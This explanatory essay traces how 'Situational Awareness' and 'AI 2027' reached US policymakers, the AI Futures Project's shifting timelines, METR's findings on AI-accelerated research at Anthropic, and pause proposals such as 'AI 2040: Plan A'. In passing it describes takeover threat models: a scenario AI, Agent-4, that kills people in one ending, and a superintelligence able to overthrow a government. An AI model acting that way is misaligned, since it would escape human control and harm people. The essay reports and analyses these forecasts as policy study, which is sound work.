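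Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's argument in full. He saw no sign of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. The best models, he wrote, had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specializing in different tasks. Five American companies were competing at the front, and open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. Sacks welcomed this because he worried most about an alliance of corporate and state power, which is harder to form when several strong companies compete. He acknowledged that the situation could change.

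Close competition in 2025 is poor evidence against AI 2027, because the scenario includes it. A three-month lead is small while everyone advances at normal speed, but a leader whose research runs 50 times faster makes 150 months of ordinary progress in those three months, or more than 12 years' worth. Sacks judged the prediction about two years before Agent-4 appears in the scenario. His evidence did count against anyone who thought a takeoff had already begun.

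In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still close competitors, as Sacks expected. But he also wrote that models had to be heavily prompted and their output checked repeatedly, and he called AGI overhyped. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the research tasks that OpenAI's agents now complete unaided count against both claims.

Sacks held to his view while he was in office. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning the public against AI. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

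The rise of Sacks and others in Washington had made Aaronson worry about how people would use Aschenbrenner's essay. Sacks wanted to beat China, but he rejected the prediction of a rapid takeoff that made the race urgent for Aschenbrenner. A White House that wanted to move fast on AI could justify it on grounds of trade, jobs and military power, without expecting a rapid takeoff.

The administration became more cautious in the summer of 2026. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes an executive order on AI security that Trump issued on June 2 and a national security memorandum that followed on June 6. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, supported the order but wanted more. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports on a letter in which he asked the administration to account, in any voluntary testing, for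 the possibility that AI might become able to improve itself without human help. The letter parallels the argument about an intelligence explosion in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which is based on the same idea.

By then Sacks had left his post. Fortune reported in June that the "former AI czar" was warning against nationalization while Trump considered public stakes in AI companies. Owning such stakes would still fall far short of the government-run project Aschenbrenner described.

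Anthropic's Mythos model probably contributed more to the new caution than either text did. Anthropic announced Mythos that spring but released it only to selected customers because it could apparently break into the systems of banks and government agencies. Members of the House voiced worry about it at a private meeting on AI, according to a press account on the website of the Office of Rep. Min. Trump's order, which dealt with cybersecurity, followed within months. Aschenbrenner had predicted that a frightening demonstration would rouse Washington in 2026 or 2027. These events fit his prediction, but they also suggest that officials responded to the demonstration and did not need his essay to explain it.

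### Comparing the routes

| Route | Best documented case | Source of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Vance and *AI 2027* | His own statement | An unanswered question about China |
| Public recommendation | Ivanka Trump and *Situational Awareness* | Her own post | No known policy |
| Advice from an author | Kokotajlo's team and Lummis's office | Kokotajlo's statement | A bill on transparency and liability |
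| A person who joined the government | Dean Ball | His 2024 article with Kokotajlo | No measure traceable to Kokotajlo |
| Think tank | Gladstone's citation of Aschenbrenner | Its 2025 report | A possible link to Congress through Beall |

Kokotajlo's advice to Lummis's office had the most concrete result, and it did not require anyone there to believe the 2027 timeline. Advisers can offer wording that suits a senator's existing aims, so the office does not have to work out for itself what follows from the scenario. Vance held a far more powerful office than Lummis, but his reading of AI 2027 led to no known proposal.

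Think tanks do not seem to have been the main way the texts reached the White House and Congress. Vance said he had read AI 2027 itself, and Kokotajlo's team dealt directly with a Senate office. At the House hearing, the alarming examples came mostly from companies and the press, while think tanks provided an estimate for an existing chip bill. RAND had begun its AGI work before either text appeared, and FAS mentioned neither text in its account of the emergency planning discussion it gave interested members of Congress.

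This comparison covers only contacts that somebody made public. Congressional staff read much more than members mention in hearings, and a think-tank analyst can explain AI 2027 to a senator's adviser without either of them writing it down. Private briefings may therefore have mattered more than the public record suggests, but the same is true of the companies' briefings. For example, the public knows that Clark met Krishnamoorthi before the hearing only because Krishnamoorthi mentioned it.

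## December 2025 to December 2026: revised forecasts and a second look at both texts

Anyone in Washington who used a date from AI 2027 had to change it four times by the end of 2026 to keep it current. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts later in December 2025, earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November, when they concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all.

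### The forecasts in order

The team has forecast dates for two milestones often enough for readers to compare its forecasts. One is AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. In April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they brought both dates forward by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. Their medians for the automated coder also moved earlier:

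| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, was 2030. By August 2026 his forecast had therefore returned to roughly its original date.

These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in each forecast. In the August forecasts reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, if ever. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. The three authors also decided in August to forecast when each milestone would arrive if companies go as fast as is technically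 possible. A government-ordered pause in 2027 would not prove such a forecast wrong, but an official planning for the actual future has to allow for one.

### What moved the dates

In 2025 the team pushed its dates back because progress was slower than in the scenario and Lifland had corrected the team's forecasting model. In April 2026 the team moved the dates earlier, mainly because of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR rates coding tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months. After new results, he put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5.

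Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks that he assumed an automated coder would have to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the team preferred a measure it calls coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. The team assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. On these estimates the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

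The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 delays the automated coder to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 brings it forward to about September 2027.

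The third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, on the theory that customers pay more for more capable AI. The team assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year (about 50% to 63% a quarter), down from tenfold earlier.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. The methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

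### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence made the August forecast out of date. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined score from many tests. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

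Progress at 1.9 times the old speed is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a forecast for a third milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

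The forecast depends on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers go faster. The figure of 1.9 also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. If AI causes 80% of that smaller acceleration, it speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

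Lifland and his colleagues also had to repair a model that had just failed. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and it gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But three months earlier the model had given those futures a very low probability, so it isn't clear how reliably they predict what comes next. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors.

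They put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027, even though their multiplier is 1.7 and the scenario's is already 3 in January 2027. The two aren't directly comparable, because the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while the 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. If algorithms and chips each contribute half, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal to produce 1.7 overall. On that assumption, reality is about on the scenario's schedule, and the five-month lead depends on how the team converts one measure into the other.

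### How the press reported the changes

The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and the Washington Post covered the later dates, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained about each outlet's coverage. Inc claimed in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, and that he was now "going back on" the prediction and expecting superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, the AI kills people in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

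The 2034 date probably came from the project's forecasting website, which at first showed results based on Lifland's assumptions. Readers who compared that date with the 2027 in the title saw a seven-year delay, although Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years. The project admitted that it had contributed to the confusion by not displaying its old medians more prominently.

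Second Thoughts published a more substantial criticism. By the team's own estimate, programmers' uplift from AI had reached only 17% of what the scenario implied for that point. The critic argued that the team's higher overall score came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, which are weak measures of how useful AI is at work. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful than that the scenario is on track, because the scenario requires AI to speed up research. METR's November estimate is the first strong evidence on whether AI is doing so.

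AP (2026) covered METR's findings the day they came out. Within two days, 凤凰网 reported that the forecast had returned to 2027, along with Kokotajlo's statement that it filled him with fear, sadness and anger. Readers in China could therefore learn that well-known American forecasters expected an intelligence explosion within about a year in the country that was ahead in AI. Mueller had warned against sending an insecure rival this kind of message.

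### Both texts against the record

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade their accuracy. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%. The table lists some of the results alongside forecasts from Situational Awareness.

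| Kind of forecast | Text | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | AI 2027 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Economic | AI 2027 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Technical | Situational Awareness | AI matches people with doctorates on GPQA within a model generation or two | OpenAI's o1 beat a panel of them in September 2024 |
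| Infrastructure | Situational Awareness | Computing power for the largest models roughly triples every year | Probably little growth in the largest training run from February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Political | AI 2027 | China gathers its AI research into one national effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Political | Situational Awareness | The laboratories merge into a government project by 2028 at the latest | They are still separate companies |

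The SWE-bench forecast was far off. The best score was 72% when the scenario appeared, and AI 2027 forecast a gain of 13 points in a few months, but the score rose by only 2.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast.

OpenAI published the GPQA result in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, only three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. He seems to have been too optimistic about the size of training runs, at least for one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had used substantially more computing power on a single model than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. They were very unsure, because companies no longer disclose these figures. If they are right, models improved that year for other reasons, such as better training methods. Aschenbrenner had also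 counted on such gains, so the error weakens his calculations more than his conclusion. Lifland and his colleagues' current forecast for 2027 is close to what Aschenbrenner called "strikingly plausible" in June 2024.

The AI 2027 team graded its own forecasts, which has obvious risks. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it had published, which contained an error. To its credit, the team reported both numbers, though a reader in 2025 could have seen only the published curve.

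The political forecasts have done worse so far. The team concedes that its chapter on China's awakening was wrong, although its forecast that Chinese models would trail by six months was close to the measured gap of about seven. Its largest error was on public opinion, where the survey it had chosen showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI. The scenario also has OpenBrain secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by this stage, but the team didn't think OpenAI or Anthropic were that secure. Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security in the laboratories has held up better than either text's prediction that governments would take charge.

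Some of these political events may just be late. If the world moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, an event 15 months into the story would take 20 months in reality, which puts China's national effort around December 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to 2028. But governments don't react to AI on a fixed schedule, and a trend line that predicts test scores well is a poor guide to a decision that Xi Jinping or Congress makes once. By late 2026, officials had better reason to take each text's technical forecasts seriously than to assume that its political forecasts would come true.

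### From a forecast to a plan

AI 2027's authors had called it a prediction and left recommendations to others. They wanted their next project to say what governments should do, and first proposed a test for such advice in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Under this test, anyone proposing a policy would write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether someone would gain by acting differently.

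They apply this to the aim of beating China to AGI by asking, as the writer Gwern did, "Then what?" Suppose America reaches AGI a year ahead and Beijing starts its own crash programme. America could sabotage that programme, sell China access or enjoy a year of rapid growth, but people who call for victory seldom say which it should do. The US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project doesn't say either, while Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the lead to work on safety and then build a coalition that enforces nonproliferation.

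Liability law also does badly on the test. When OpenBrain, with a Chinese rival two months behind, has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, the prospect of a lawsuit hardly matters. The team accepts that a modest measure can be worth having even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, which they had tentatively endorsed, would need that exception.

The test changed their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed.

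A good story doesn't show that a policy is good, and the team compares such a story to the blueprint a builder must submit before anyone considers the bid. Writing a future out in detail can also make it feel more likely than it is. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which every country follows its interests may rest on a false assumption. An official could guard against both problems by testing a policy in several different stories, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends.

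#### AI 2040: Plan A

The result, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on July 9, 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the plan's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

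The agreement makes all AI research public, so each government can see what the other's companies are doing and enforce limits on it. Publication also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase recalls the deterrence proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which each power can disable the other's AI projects. In Plan A that threat backs up an agreement, so neither side has to guess from satellite pictures how far the other has got.

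Plan A favors openness because it treats a small group of people as almost as great a danger as the machines. It warns that even if a company learned to control a superintelligence, a handful of people might command the only superintelligences in existence for some months. Aschenbrenner wanted a few hundred researchers to work in secret and the United States to have a clear lead, but Plan A gives up both the secrecy and the lead.

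As Abraham and her colleagues at RAND had stressed, an agreement to go slowly needs a way for each country to check on the other. Vaynman and Volpe had worried that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. Publishing the research removes much of the commercial risk, but generals will still want to hide what their systems can do. Publication also gives everyone the methods needed for a hidden project, so the agreement would depend even more on finding every large stock of chips.

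China's willingness is equally uncertain. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting at the Capitol doubted that China was racing to AGI at all. If they were right, China would lose little from a delay, but its leaders would also have little reason to accept foreign inspections to get one.

Tóth Csaba, a reader who admired the plan, thought its weakest assumptions concerned American politics. The plan needs leaders to accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that everything about it affects relations with China. He thought leaders who believed this would take over the AI companies, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project. Without that belief, he thought, they would see no reason for an agreement with Beijing. But governments could control AI companies without owning them, as they already control what arms makers build and sell.

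By November the plan had a more urgent, self-inflicted problem, because an agreement in 2029 would come about two years too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. Lifland and his colleagues therefore called for an industry-wide pause first, followed by the international agreement. In August they had already published tentative proposals for slowing American companies by law. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

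### Who changed position in November 2026

A new forecast came from Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wanted the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their weights and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal the system halfway through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner had started from the same fear of theft but concluded that America should build faster, with better security.

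Greenblatt had moved in the same direction, though less far. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His reason was that AI could now often complete very large programming jobs if a computer could easily check the result.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, compared the findings with Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest pace that the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is slightly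 below the threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, was less impressed by the sudden conversions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to listen, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their acceleration for months. He advised planners against plans that assume there is time after 2027, and against plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

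On November 19 the American military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, as AI speeds up research in what could become a runaway loop. The defence press was now running headlines about the kind of prediction that, two years earlier, had needed a 165-page essay by a dismissed OpenAI employee to get attention.

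Faster progress inside a laboratory doesn't disprove the main claim of "AI as Normal Technology", that society adapts to AI slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also doubted that handing research to AI would produce new ideas any faster, and METR's findings count against that doubt. The findings aren't conclusive, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An intelligence explosion also requires AI to choose which experiments are worth running, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Halstead cites preliminary results in which an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts at this kind of judgement, but those tests also used only problems whose answers a computer can check.
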